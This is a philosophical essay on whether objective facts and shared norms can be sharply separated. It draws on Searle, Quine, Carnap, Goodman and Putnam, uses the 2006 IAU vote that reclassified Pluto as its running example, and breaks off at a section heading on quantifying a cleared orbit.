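# Whether the Boundary Between Objective Fact and Shared Norm Is Fuzzy

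## What the question asks

Some statements are true whatever anyone thinks about them. Others are true only because a community uses a word, or follows a rule, in a particular way. Whether a sharp line separates them is an old question in philosophy, and a practical one for anybody who has to mark a statement right or wrong. Three sentences about one small, icy world show where the difficulty lies:

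- Pluto's mean radius is about 1,188 km.
- Pluto is not a planet.
- Pluto deserves to be a planet.

Nimmo, Umurhan and colleagues (2016) measured Pluto's radius in *Mean radius and shape of Pluto and Charon from New Horizons images*. They located the edge of Pluto's sunlit disc in photographs that the New Horizons spacecraft took on its approach in 2015, and from it calculated a radius of 1,188.3 km, give or take 1.6 km. Members of the International Astronomical Union, the worldwide body of astronomers, excluded Pluto from the planets by voting for a definition of "planet" that leaves it out (IAU, 2006). Neither a photograph nor a vote would settle whether Pluto deserves to be a planet, because someone who thinks it does can know the radius and still believe that the astronomers voted wrongly.

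Many schoolchildren learn to sort sentences like these into facts and opinions. Barry, in *Facts vs. Opinions*, reports one classroom's definitions, in which a fact is something true that one can test or prove, and an opinion is what someone thinks, feels or believes. These overlap, because Nimmo and colleagues have tested the claim about the radius and also believe it. "Pluto is not a planet" fits neither definition well. If it is a fact, then a vote seems to have changed a fact about the solar system. If it is an opinion, then a pupil who writes that Mars is not a planet has only expressed a different opinion, and no teacher would accept that.

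*The Fact/Opinion Distinction*, an essay by the philosopher John Corvino in The Philosophers' Magazine, traces the confusion to three contrasts that people run together: belief against reality, subjective against objective, and description against evaluation. The first does not sort the Pluto sentences, since all of them express somebody's belief. The third groups the radius sentence with "not a planet" as descriptions and leaves only "deserves" as an evaluation. Corvino proposes counting a statement as factual if its content is objective and the evidence supports it well, and as opinion if it fails on either count. The problem is that a statement's category then depends on the state of the evidence. "Pluto's mean radius is about 1,188 km" would have been an opinion in 1992, when astronomers lacked the evidence for it, and would be a fact now, even though Pluto's size has not changed.

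Hutchins and Kelley (2023), in *Fact and Opinion*, also judge the usual criteria inadequate, but they grant that the distinction between fact and opinion still matters culturally. Barry would drop the distinction and teach students to separate descriptive claims from evaluative ones. This handles claims that use "deserves", but separating a measured radius from a definition adopted by vote also requires the idea of a norm.

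### Statements, norms and values

The encyclopedia article *Non-Truth-Conditional Meaning* describes a statement as what someone says by using a sentence, something a person can assert or believe and can assess as true or false. Philosophers often speak of propositions instead, and Engel (1998), in *Propositions, sentences and statements*, also holds that these must be able to be true or false. Questions and commands can't be either.

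A statement's truth condition is how things have to be for the statement to be true. "Pluto's radius is about 1,188 km" is true if the distance from Pluto's centre to its surface averages about that much. We can't fully state the truth condition of "Pluto is not a planet" without knowing what a body must be like to count as a planet. "Pluto deserves to be a planet" also requires a view about what makes a body deserve that status, and people who agree on the meaning of "planet" can still disagree about this.

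Philosophers dispute what a fact is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three popular views: a fact is a true statement or other bearer of truth, a state of affairs that obtains, or an entity of its own kind. The question in this report depends little on which view is right. An objective fact is something that is the case whatever anyone believes, prefers or agrees to.

"Norm" also has several uses. *Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson, 2011) uses it for a rule that some group accepts, such as the French rule of addressing strangers as "vous". It sets aside the statistical use, as in "two cars are the norm in Australian households", and the moral philosopher's use, in which a norm is a valid principle even if no society has ever accepted it. In this report, a shared norm is therefore a rule that a community follows and expects its members to follow.

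Southwood and Eriksson use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of chess to explain what accepting a rule involves. Chess players move the queen in similar ways, but they also criticise wrong moves and accept such criticism of their own moves as legitimate. Rules for applying words work the same way. When a teacher corrects a pupil's "nine planets" to "eight", the teacher is holding the pupil to a standard, and the pupil accepts it by rubbing out the nine. A shared-norm belief is one that counts as correct partly because a community follows a particular norm.

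A convention is a shared norm that could have been different and would have served if everyone had followed the alternative. The stock example is the side of the road. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. Applied to Australia, Lewis's conditions run as follows:

1. Almost every driver keeps left.
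2. Almost every driver expects the others to keep left.
3. Drivers have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of behaviour.
4. Given that almost everyone keeps left, drivers prefer that any further driver do so as well.
5. If almost everyone kept right, drivers would prefer that any further driver keep right.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge among the drivers. The fifth condition makes keeping left a convention and not just a sensible habit. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, and the roads went on working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), most philosophical treatments share this idea that conventions are "up to us", in that neither human nature nor the non-human world dictates them.

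Lewis thought that every convention is also a socially enforced norm. Southwood and Eriksson disagree. They think a convention is a regularity in behaviour that people want to join because others do, whereas a norm makes people answerable to one another and can survive even when they mostly break it. *Convention for One* argues that even a single person can have conventions, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. These disputes matter less for a word like "planet", because speakers both benefit from using the word in the same way and correct each other's use of it.

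A value judgement is a judgement that something is good, bad, important or worth doing. "Pluto deserves to be a planet" is a value judgement, since Barry lists "deserved" as an evaluative term. "Many people think that Pluto deserves to be a planet" is a claim about what people think, which a pollster could check, so it is not a value judgement. Barry finds that students often miss this difference because they look for evaluative words instead of asking what the speaker is claiming.

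People enforce both the rule of the road and rules against cruelty, but only the rule of the road seems to be a convention. If all Australians began driving on the right tomorrow, keeping left would become the mistake, but if they all came to approve of cruelty, few onlookers would conclude that it had become acceptable. *On the Nature of Social and Institutional Reality* (Lagerspetz, Ikäheimo and Kotkavirta, 2001) draws the contrast with money and meat. If a society accepts something as money, each person in it has a reason to do the same. The fact that a society permits eating meat is no argument against vegetarianism, or at least anyone who thinks it is must face the problems of moral relativism.

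In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Southwood admits that a convincing account of the difference between moral and conventional judgements has been hard to find. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Southwood distinguishes them by the grounds a person has in mind or would offer if pushed. "Keep left, because that is what people do here" is grounded in a social practice, while "Keep left, or you will kill somebody" is grounded in a moral principle, and the practice only creates the circumstances in which that principle applies. Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman, hold that moral truths themselves result from social convention. Their theory is about what makes moral judgements true, so one can accept it and still notice that people who condemn cruelty seldom cite local custom as their reason.

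Depending on a norm is also different from being contested. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the rate at which the Earth loses heat that it was between 20 million and 400 million years old. Many geologists argued that it was far older, but nobody in the dispute proposed a new rule for the word "age". Radioactive dating eventually gave about 4.5 billion years. Nimmo and colleagues review a smaller disagreement of the same sort, about Pluto's radius. A 1992 estimate was 1,150 km with a stated error of 7 km, a 1994 estimate was 1,179 km with an error of 24 km, and work published in 2009 gave a range of 1,169 to 1,193 km, partly because Pluto's thin atmosphere complicates measurements from Earth.

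Barry reports that one of the most common mistakes students make is treating a contentious descriptive claim as an evaluative one. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Corvino explains why this is a mistake. If only uncontroversial claims counted as facts, "the Earth orbits the Sun" would state a fact in Europe today but would not have stated one there in the Middle Ages. An uncontroversial claim can also depend on a shared norm. No one disputes that bishops in chess move diagonally, but this is true only because of a rule.

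### Two senses of "objective"

The word "objective" has caused confusion because it has two senses, which Searle distinguishes in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Things are objective in the ontological sense if they exist independently of minds. Mountains are objective in this sense, but pains are not, because a pain exists only if someone feels it. Judgements are objective in the epistemic sense if people can decide whether they are true independently of anyone's attitudes or feelings. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is objective in this sense, unlike "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens".

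A thing can be objective in one sense while a judgement about it is subjective in the other, and vice versa. Mount Everest exists independently of minds, but the judgement that it is more beautiful than Mount Whitney depends on attitudes. A pain in the lower back exists only in a mind, but whether a patient has one does not depend on what observers think or feel about it. Searle is mainly interested in things like banknotes. A piece of paper is money only because people accept it as money, but it is not just the owner's opinion that the paper is a five-dollar bill. Searle calls such facts institutional because they need human institutions to exist.

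Searle calls the banknote's status an objective fact in the epistemic sense. Under the stricter definition given earlier, it is not an objective fact, because the banknote would lose that status if people stopped agreeing to it. The back pain is an objective fact under that definition, because it hurts whatever anyone believes or agrees to. Searle's rough test for whether a feature is independent of observers is whether it could exist if there had never been any sentient beings, as Pluto's radius clearly could.

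"Pluto is not a planet" is objective in the epistemic sense, at least for people who accept the IAU's definition, because they can check Pluto's orbit against that definition without consulting their feelings. But astronomers may only have decided what the word "planet" refers to, without making Pluto a non-planet in the way that people make paper into money.

### Strict questions of fact

A different way to draw the line starts from questions. According to Arbital's *Strictly factual question*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, a strict question of fact is one whose answer depends only on the state of the material universe and on sufficiently straightforward mathematics. Whoever asks it may be uncertain about the world, but not about definitions, values or viewpoints. Arbital explains the idea with pairs of questions that sound alike:

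| Strict question of fact | Not yet a strict question of fact | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did Sally claim more charitable donations as a tax deduction than Bob? | Is Sally a more charitable person than Bob? | What being charitable means |
| What happens if I press the giant red button? | Should I press it? | What "should" means |
| Are there unicorns anywhere on Earth? | Do unicorns exist? | How far "exist" reaches: to distant space, or to other mathematical universes |

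In mathematics, whether a search through all proofs shorter than a billion steps will find a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic is a strict question. Whether an endless search would find one in set theory is not a strict question, because "forever" is harder to define than a very large number. Arbital also concedes that questions about what would happen if someone pressed a button become less straightforward under philosophical scrutiny, but accepts them because everyday cases, such as switching on a blender with a fork inside, have plain enough answers.

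The words "not yet" matter because one can often make a loose question strict by defining its loose word. But the strict question may no longer be the one people cared about. For example, a definition of generosity based on tax deductions would leave out Sally, who might give away half her income in cash and never claim a deduction.

The tax example also shows that a question can be strictly factual without its answer being an objective fact in the sense defined above, a point Arbital does not mention. Tax deductions exist only because a legislature created them, so the strict question about Sally and Bob is entirely about an institution. It is strict because the law and the forms leave nothing relevant undefined. "Is Pluto a planet?" is loose as it stands, and "Does Pluto meet the IAU's 2006 definition?" is much stricter. "Does Pluto deserve to be a planet?" stays loose until somebody defines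 "deserve."

### Three things "fuzzy" can mean

People who call the boundary between objective fact and shared norm fuzzy may be making different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

People who call the boundary fuzzy may mean that some statements are borderline cases, which even a person who knew all the physical facts and all the community's rules could not place on either side. One good example would establish this, but it must be borderline between fact and norm. The IAU's resolution provides for a process to assign "borderline objects" to the dwarf planets or to other categories, but an object's being a borderline dwarf planet does not make the statement "this is a dwarf planet" borderline between fact and norm. Vagueness in the idea of a norm would be more relevant. Southwood and Eriksson think that a principle is a group's norm when a significant proportion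 of the members accept it, and they grant that this is vague. Searle similarly describes the epistemic contrast between objective and subjective as a matter of degree.

Or they may mean that most statements depend partly on how the world is and partly on a shared rule. Showing this would require a representative sample of the statements people actually make and a method for separating the two parts of each. Even a very high count of mixed statements would not show that the boundary between the parts is fuzzy, because things can be mixed throughout and still be measured separately, as salt and water can in seawater.

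Sometimes the claim is only that people disagree about where to draw the line, and the evidence for that comes from psychology. *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, by Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, describes work in which people reached opposite verdicts on whether a statement was true, depending on whether its source was trying to inform or deceive, even though they knew exactly how accurate it was. Barry mentions research suggesting that people call a claim a fact when it suits what they already believe. Findings like these are about how people classify statements, and people can disagree about where a perfectly sharp line lies, much as astronomers disagreed about Pluto's radius. Disagreement would be better evidence of borderline cases if it persisted among informed people who had first made sure they were using words the same way.

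## Two ways a convention can enter a true statement

A convention can determine what a statement means, or it can help create the fact that the statement describes. The way English speakers use "killed" determines what "Brutus killed Caesar" means, but whether it is true depends on what happened in Rome. Money itself depends on convention, because without people's acceptance of banknotes there would be no money to make true claims about. The vote on the word "planet" may have changed only what people mean by certain sentences, or it may have changed Pluto's status, much as acceptance turns paper into money. Philosophers who argue that facts depend on convention sometimes show only that words do, and then conclude that things do as well.

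### Fixing the meaning of a sentence

"Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if Brutus had spared Caesar. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), observes that it would also be false if "killed" meant "begat". In that second case, Brutus would still have killed Caesar, but English speakers would need a different word to report it.

Every sentence depends on language in this way, even a plain report of a measurement. If English speakers used "kilometre" for the distance they now call a mile, Pluto would be the same size, but "Pluto's mean radius is about 1,188 km" would be false because the radius is about 738 miles. So this dependence can't distinguish statements of objective fact from statements that rest on shared norms.

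One could go further and divide each truth into a linguistic part and a factual part, with the factual part empty in some sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives the example "Ophthalmologists are doctors", which people seem to know just from knowing the words. To know that "Ophthalmologists are rich" is true, they would also have to know something about the world. Philosophers call the first sentence analytic and the second synthetic. Quine denied that anyone had drawn a boundary between the two kinds.

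Quine argues, in part, that explanations of "analytic" are circular. "No bachelor is married" becomes the logical truth "No unmarried man is married" when one swaps "bachelor" for its synonym, but this explanation relies on synonymy, which also needs explaining. A dictionary does not explain it, since a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two alike. Applying to exactly the same things does not make two expressions synonymous either, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may do so but differ in meaning. One could distinguish the cases by saying that bachelors are necessarily unmarried men, whereas creatures with hearts only happen to have kidneys. But "necessarily" here has to mean something like "analytically", the word being explained.

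The rest of the case is about evidence. Nimmo and colleagues' figure for Pluto's radius rests on photographs and on assumptions about the camera and its distance from Pluto. If a later measurement disagreed, astronomers could give up the radius or one of the assumptions. Quine concluded that science as a whole depends on both language and experience, but that it is "nonsense" to look for a linguistic component and a factual component in a single statement. On this view a true statement is like the area of a rectangle, which depends on both length and width, but nobody can say how many of the square metres come from the length.

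Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, replied that Quine had shown at most that philosophers explain the analytic-synthetic distinction badly. People who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on how to apply them, even to new sentences, and Grice and Strawson took this as strong evidence that the words mark some real difference. This is their weakest argument. Pigden objects in *Two Dogmatists* that people may agree on how to sort sentences without one real difference behind the sorting, because a list of smaller categories would produce the same agreement. Grice and Strawson allow that a mistaken theory could lead philosophers to sort sentences consistently, though they think it would take a great deal of argument to show that this has happened.

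In their example, a man claims that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. Listeners won't believe him, but they would have to if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it. Now suppose he claims that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally. Listeners would say that they did not understand him, and any creature he then showed them would at most help them see what he had meant. So one can explain the distinction through the difference between disbelieving someone and failing to understand them, without using "synonymous", "necessarily" or any other word in Quine's circle.

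Quine also held that people could give up any statement if they changed enough of their other beliefs. Grice and Strawson accept this, but they distinguish admitting that a statement was false from changing the concepts in it. If Pluto had turned out to be a flaw on a photographic plate, astronomers would have admitted that "There are nine planets" was false. They could also abandon the sentence, without learning anything new about Pluto, by using "planet" differently. We can tell these changes apart even if we cannot divide a statement's truth between fact and convention, just as we can measure which side of a rectangle has grown even though we cannot divide its area between its sides. Grice and Strawson add that there may be cases, especially in science, where it is pointless to ask whether a changed verdict reflects a changed concept. A few such cases would blur the distinction but not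 eliminate it.

Quine may still be right that no one can define "analytic" to a strict standard. But sorting facts from norms only requires being able to tell, in a given case, whether a change in the world or a change in a word's meaning would change whether the statement is true. Quine's own remark about Brutus relies on that ability.

### Choosing a framework

Quine aimed much of his criticism at Rudolf Carnap, who thought that choosing a language and describing the world in it were different activities. Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, uses the term "linguistic framework" for a system of new ways of speaking with its own rules. People adopt a framework to talk about a new kind of entity, and can then ask internal questions, which are questions asked within the framework. Someone talking about ordinary physical things can ask whether there is a white piece of paper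 on the desk, and look. Someone doing arithmetic can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and work out that 101 is prime.

External questions are about the whole system, such as whether there are really physical things, or really numbers. Carnap could think of no evidence that both sides in the dispute over numbers would regard as relevant, and he suspected that the question only looked theoretical. That leaves the practical question of whether to adopt the way of speaking, a choice that can be more or less useful but not true or false.

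This does not make the choice arbitrary. Carnap points out that physicists use real numbers for positions, although every measurement yields a rational number, one that can be written as a fraction. They could use only fractions without contradicting any observation, but they would lose ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a unit square is √2, which is not a rational number. The choice of three spatial coordinates depends more on experience. Carnap thought it might be advisable to use four if a ball really did move out of a sealed box, as people at séances alleged.

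Philosophers still dispute what a framework is. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton 2021) discusses Matti Eklund's proposal that it is simply a natural language, such as English. Carnap's own examples introduce whole categories of entities. A definition of "planet" is much narrower, but we can separate the questions about it in the same way. We find out by observation whether Pluto fits a certain definition. Whether astronomers should adopt that definition is a practical question, and their knowledge of the solar system can make the choice sensible without making it true.

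In a footnote, Carnap reports that Quine does not accept the distinction, because Quine sees no sharp line between accepting a language and accepting an assertion. *Carnap's internal and external questions* (Bird, 2003) describes a consensus that Quine's criticism succeeded, and argues against it. Carnap and Quine gave nearly the same advice about choosing a language, and Carnap quotes with approval Quine's recommendation of "tolerance and an experimental spirit." They differ over what follows from a language's success. Carnap thought success made a language advisable but was no evidence that its entities were real, whereas Quine's view leaves no sharp line between concluding that a language is advisable and concluding that its entities are real. Carnap's description seems to fit better when people agree on all the measurements of an object and are choosing between two definitions of one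 word.

### Making the fact itself

A banknote depends on convention in a way that Caesar's death does not. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives the general form of the rule as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain printed piece of paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but the bill buys groceries because people accept that it does. The paper's structure hardly matters, as long as people can carry it, recognise it and not easily forge it. As Tieffenbach explains, the X and Y terms refer to the same thing under different descriptions, so the formula does not add a second object.

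Searle uses the example of a wall to show how a boundary can come to depend on acceptance instead of physical structure. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall keeps people out because they can't easily climb it. Over the years it decays until only a line of stones is left. If people go on treating the stones as a boundary they are not supposed to cross, the line still keeps them out, although anyone could step over it. Legal borders often lack even a line of stones. Much of Utah's border follows lines of latitude and longitude, and a hiker could cross it without noticing any change in the ground.

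What something counts as also depends on the context. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto, who found that in many poor countries people hold land without title deeds. Their neighbours recognise the land as their property, but a bank that requires a deed before making a loan does not. These rules also build on one another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence can count as making a promise, and the promise can count as entering a contract. Similarly, the right words count as a declaration of war when the right person utters them.

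Pluto passes Searle's test of whether a thing could exist without sentient beings. It orbited the Sun for billions of years before Clyde Tombaugh found it in 1930, and would have done so even if no astronomer had ever looked. Money fails the test because if everyone stopped accepting twenty-dollar bills, the paper and ink would still exist, but their owners could not buy bread with them.

The test is easy to misapply, because a world without people also has no English. The question is whether the sentence, with its present meaning, would be true of a world without the convention. "Brutus killed Caesar" passes, since Brutus did it centuries before anyone spoke English. "This is a twenty-dollar bill" would be false in a world where nobody had ever accepted dollars, however people used the words. On the IAU's definition, "Pluto is not a planet" was true of Pluto long before anyone voted. But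 "Astronomers do not call Pluto a planet" is about the astronomers' convention, and was false for most of the twentieth century.

The formula does not cover every case. In a published exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith asked whether a blip on a computer disk counts as money, and suggested trying to buy something with it. The blip seems only to record that someone has money. Searle came to agree that money needs no physical object, and compared it to blindfold chess, in which the players move no pieces. Similarly, a corporation needs officers and a mailing address, but no physical thing has to count as the corporation. In such cases there is a Y without an X, and people just accept that somebody has certain powers, such as the power to spend a thousand dollars. This correction makes institutional facts depend more heavily on acceptance, since they may consist of nothing else.

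### Whether conventions make the world

Some philosophers have held that stars depend on us too. Goodman's (1984) *Notes on the Well-Made World* defends the idea that people make worlds by making "versions", which include descriptions and pictures. One argument starts from constellations. The stars in a constellation are older than astronomy. But if the constellation itself existed before anyone picked it out, then every possible grouping of stars is a constellation, and Goodman suggests that the word no longer distinguishes anything. So people must make constellations by selecting some groupings and not others. In the same way, the argument continues, "we make stars by drawing certain boundaries rather than others".

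Scheffler (1980), in *The wonderful worlds of Goodman*, asked how people could have made the stars, which existed long before any version did. The abstract of Goodman's *On some worldly worries* (1993) repeats that right versions make worlds, and that a new version can make an old world. Scheffler also pointed out that calling something a star does not make it one. According to the philosopher Hwang Yu-kyung, Goodman answered that nobody has to name each star individually, because a thing need only fall under a general label, within a version, that distinguishes stars from other things.

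This answer explains how a word can apply to stars that no one has seen, but not how using the word could produce them. The comparison with constellations doesn't help either. "Constellation", as Goodman uses it, means a grouping that somebody has picked out, so nothing could be one until somebody did. "Star" means, roughly, a large ball of hot gas that shines by its own light, and this definition doesn't refer to anyone's choices. Unlike constellations, stars pass Searle's test. Drawing the boundary differently, for instance by excluding the dimmest stars, would change how many things people call stars but not how bright any of them are.

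In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian argues that making things by drawing boundaries requires something to draw them on. A cook can cut dough into many shapes, but needs the dough first. If the material has some features before anyone describes it, then there are facts that no one constructed. But on Goodman's view, as Scheffler's chapter *Worlds and versions* (2010) summarises it, people make new versions out of earlier ones, so each layer of material is itself made. However, people have existed for only a small part of the universe's history, and the chain of versions can't be longer than the history of its makers. Scheffler's chapter criticises worldmaking in the "objectual" sense, the claim that people make the objects and not only the versions. Goodman's position is much easier to accept without that claim.

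*Construction and Worldmaking* (2009) argues that Goodman's view is coherent and does not imply that "anything goes", because only some versions are right. But if a version can be wrong even when its makers did everything they set out to do, then making it was not enough to make it right. Goodman grants that no one brings a flat Earth into existence by describing it.

Hilary Putnam's argument in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987) is harder to answer, because it needs no one to make a star. Take a world with exactly three individuals, a, b and c. Someone who counts only individuals finds three objects. Some logicians hold that any individuals taken together make up a further object, called their sum. On that scheme the objects are:

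- the individuals a, b and c
- the sums of two, a+b, a+c and b+c
- the sum of all three, a+b+c

Three individuals make seven objects if every combination of them also counts as an object. In general, *n* individuals yield 2ⁿ − 1 objects, because each individual is either in or out of a given combination, and the empty combination doesn't count. Putnam concluded that the question "How many objects are there?" has no answer until someone chooses a conceptual scheme.

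One reply is that the two people use "object" differently and so don't disagree. Similarly, someone who counts three people in a room doesn't disagree with someone who counts the seven possible committees of one or more of those people. Both can accept that there are three individuals and seven ways to select at least one of them. On this reply, convention settles what "object" means, and the three individuals determine how many objects there are under each meaning.

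But perhaps both people use "object" for anything that exists. Then they disagree about whether a+b exists, and it seems that one of them must be wrong. The account of truth in van Inwagen (2013), *Philosophy, politics, and objective truth*, supports this second reply. On that account, a statement is true or false because of what the objects it is about are like. If a doctor says that a patient has cancer, only what is going on in the patient's body can make this true, whatever the patient hopes. Likewise, the claim that a+b exists in Putnam's world would be true or false because of what is there, not because of anyone's scheme.

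Putnam can object that no observation would reveal whether a+b exists, and Carnap would say that this makes it a practical question about language. So the dispute over sums remains open, unlike the dispute over stars, but it still doesn't show people making an object by convention. If the question is about language, adopting the second scheme changes how people count, and if it is about the world, the sum was there or not before anyone counted. Van Inwagen also argues that no one can coherently assert that there is no objective truth, because asserting anything implies that it is objectively true. That argument works against someone who rejects objective truth altogether, but Putnam's example requires only that some questions are incomplete.

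The central reply to all these arguments is that choosing which proposition a sentence expresses does not make that proposition true. A sentence is true if it expresses a proposition and that proposition is true. A convention about "killed" helps determine which proposition "Brutus killed Caesar" expresses, but whether that proposition is true depends on what Brutus did. Quine distrusted propositions and would not have put the reply this way, but the reply does not depend on them. If English speakers agreed tomorrow to use "killed" to mean "begat", historians would have no reason to change their view of how Caesar died.

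People's acceptance of a piece of paper as payment helps make it true that the paper is worth twenty dollars. Institutional facts like this one may look like an exception, but the acceptance involved is not acceptance of a meaning for the word "dollar". The note would buy the same groceries if Americans renamed the dollar the "crown" and changed nothing else, but it would buy nothing if they kept the name and stopped taking the notes.

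### Writing the definition into the statement

When people use a word differently, a speaker can include the definition in the statement, in the form "by definition D, *x* is F". Suppose Ana is nineteen. She is an adult by a definition that requires a person to be at least eighteen, but not by one that requires twenty-one. Saying only "Ana is an adult" may start an argument, but people on either side can accept both statements that include a definition, because both are true.

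Goodman raises a difficulty for rewrites of this kind. Someone who says that the Earth stands still in a system centred on the Earth, but moves in one centred on the Sun, has reported only what the systems' authors hold and not how the Earth behaves. According to some systems the Earth is flat. The objection works if "by definition D" means only that someone who accepts D would call Ana an adult. But the rewrite can also mean that Ana meets the conditions in D. If D is

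*x* is an adult if and only if *x* is a person aged eighteen or over,

then "by D, Ana is an adult" amounts to "Ana is a person aged eighteen or over". The word "adult" has dropped out, and what is left is a claim about Ana that her birth certificate can confirm or refute. Flat-Earth theories don't become true in this way, because they do more than define "flat". They describe the Earth as having a shape that it lacks.

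The rewritten claim still contains conventions, including one in "aged eighteen". By the count most countries use, a person born on 31 December 2007 was seventeen on 2 January 2025. By the traditional Korean count, in which a baby is one at birth and everyone gains a year on New Year's Day, the same person was nineteen. So D needs a further definition, perhaps that about 568 million seconds have passed since the birth. The claim then depends on the meanings of "second" and "birth". One could define these too, but some words will always remain undefined. Van Inwagen argues that because people understand only finitely many words and phrases, and definitions must not be circular, anyone who understands any words must understand some without a definition. Quine similarly concluded that definitions, except those that introduce new abbreviations, rest on words that people already use alike.

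The rewrite therefore moves the dependence on convention into the words of D. This helps when people apply those words to the case in the same way, as people arguing about whether Ana is an adult probably do with "second". The rewritten statement then depends on language only as "Brutus killed Caesar" does, and no one thinks that makes Caesar's death a matter of convention. The rewrite doesn't help if D contains a word as disputed as the one it replaced. For example, defining "adult" as "a person mature enough to vote" would only move the argument to "mature enough".

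An institutional fact depends on what people accept, not only on how the disputed word is defined. Even "By United States law, this note is worth twenty dollars" depends on acceptance, because there would be no United States law without it. A speaker could make only the conditional claim "if people accept notes like this one as worth twenty dollars, then this note is worth twenty dollars", which would be true even if nobody had ever accepted a note. But that claim leaves out whether people do accept such notes, which a shopkeeper needs to know.

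The rewrite also does not help anyone choose a definition. Quine noted that two definitions can serve equally well in the cases people care about and still differ elsewhere. Both definitions of "adult" classify a three-year-old as a child and a forty-year-old as an adult, but Ana is an adult under only one of them. A barman who knows this still has to find out which definition the licensing law uses.

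## What astronomers measured and what they decided about Pluto

Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930 during a search that Percival Lowell had begun a quarter of a century earlier. Lowell believed that an unseen "Planet X" was disturbing the orbits of Uranus and Neptune. The apparent disturbances were observational errors, and Pluto is too small to have caused them, so Tombaugh was lucky to find anything near the predicted place. In *Pluto and the Platypus*, a philosopher's study of the dispute, Slater quotes the announcement of a body beyond Neptune that was neither a comet nor an asteroid and roughly fitted Lowell's prediction. Astronomers had measured the body's position and motion, but they called it a planet largely by elimination, because they had no other category for it.

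Later measurements made Pluto look less like the other eight planets. Early estimates put it at about Earth's size, but it has a fifth of Earth's diameter and about 0.2% of its mass. Its orbit is tilted by 17 degrees and crosses Neptune's. The two never collide because they are in a resonance, with Pluto going round the Sun exactly twice for every three orbits by Neptune. Slater points out that being odd was not enough to disqualify Pluto. An extraordinarily tall person is still human, because height has no bearing on who belongs to the species. Somebody has to decide which oddities matter for being a planet, because more accurate measurements of Pluto don't settle that question.

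In 1992 astronomers found a second body in the region beyond Neptune now known as the Kuiper Belt, and over the next decade or so they found hundreds more. In July 2005 Michael Brown, Chadwick Trujillo and David Rabinowitz announced Eris, which seemed to be larger than Pluto and had a moon of its own. As Slater notes, none of these discoveries was about Pluto itself. Astronomers could respond to them by counting Eris, and perhaps many similar bodies, as planets, or they could stop counting Pluto as one. David Jewitt, who had helped find the 1992 object, thought the second option made more sense, but he also wrote that "the choice you make is up to you".

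A third option, which Brown had favoured according to *IAU Planet Definition* (2008), was to keep the nine historical planets and add any newly found body bigger than the smallest of them. That rule would have made Eris the tenth planet in 2005. *The Pluto System After New Horizons* (Stern, Grundy and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2015 flyby established Pluto as the largest body in the Kuiper Belt, but Eris is still the more massive of the two. Whether Eris would have remained a planet after those ten years therefore depends on whether "bigger" refers to diameter or mass.

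### The vote in Prague

The International Astronomical Union asked a seven-member committee to define "planet", and the committee published a draft on 16 August 2006, during the IAU's General Assembly in Prague. *Q&A*, an explanation of the draft on Space.com, counts twelve planets under it: the traditional nine, Ceres (the largest asteroid), Pluto's moon Charon, and Eris. Eight days later, IAU members adopted a definition that gives eight. Nobody had measured anything new about Ceres or Charon in between. *The IAU Planet Definition Draft Resolution* states that recent discoveries "force us to create a new definition". The adopted text more accurately replaces "force us" with "lead us".

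In the version that the members adopted, a planet is a celestial body that

1. is in orbit around the Sun,
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
3. "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

A dwarf planet meets the first two conditions but not the third, and is not a satellite. The IAU treats dwarf planets as a separate class, not a kind of planet. A footnote lists the eight planets, from Mercury to Neptune.

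The footnote matters because the resolution puts no number on "cleared" or "nearly round". Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024) recall in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets* that prominent planetary scientists read the text as excluding Earth and Jupiter, whose orbits still have asteroids in them, or Mercury and Venus, which may be slightly out of the required equilibrium. The footnote rules out these readings by listing all four as planets, so Earth's orbit must count as cleared. But the list doesn't help astronomers classify a body they have yet to find.

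The members voted on four proposals about planets and Pluto, with these results from the IAU's own press release:

| Resolution | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5A | Adopt the definition of "planet" | Passed by a "great majority", not counted |
| 5B | Call the eight "classical planets" instead | Failed, with 91 in favour and many more against |
| 6A | Recognise Pluto as a dwarf planet and the prototype of a new class | Passed, 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions |
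| 6B | Name that class "Plutonian objects" | Failed, 183 to 186 |

Resolution 5B would have allowed dwarf planets to count as another kind of planet. Resolution 6B would have passed if two of its opponents had voted for it.

Critics have complained about the procedure ever since. Only members in the room could vote, about 400 out of 9,000 according to Margot and colleagues. Engvold (2006), the IAU's general secretary, sent members a notice on 13 July announcing four resolutions, and the one on planets came later, as the fifth. The AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), the professional body of American planetary scientists, told teachers that the discussion was continuing and that astronomers had written the final resolutions in only a few days.

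These complaints would make no sense about a measurement. A vote by 9,000 astronomers on Pluto's radius would have added no evidence about its size beyond what the voters already had. But if more members had voted on the word "planet", they could have chosen a different definition, which would then have been the IAU's. The press release describes Resolution 5A only as the principal definition "for the IAU usage" of the word. The vote did create an institutional fact, that the IAU recognises eight planets, and in 2006 it changed the answer that many teachers marked as correct.

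### Putting numbers on a cleared orbit

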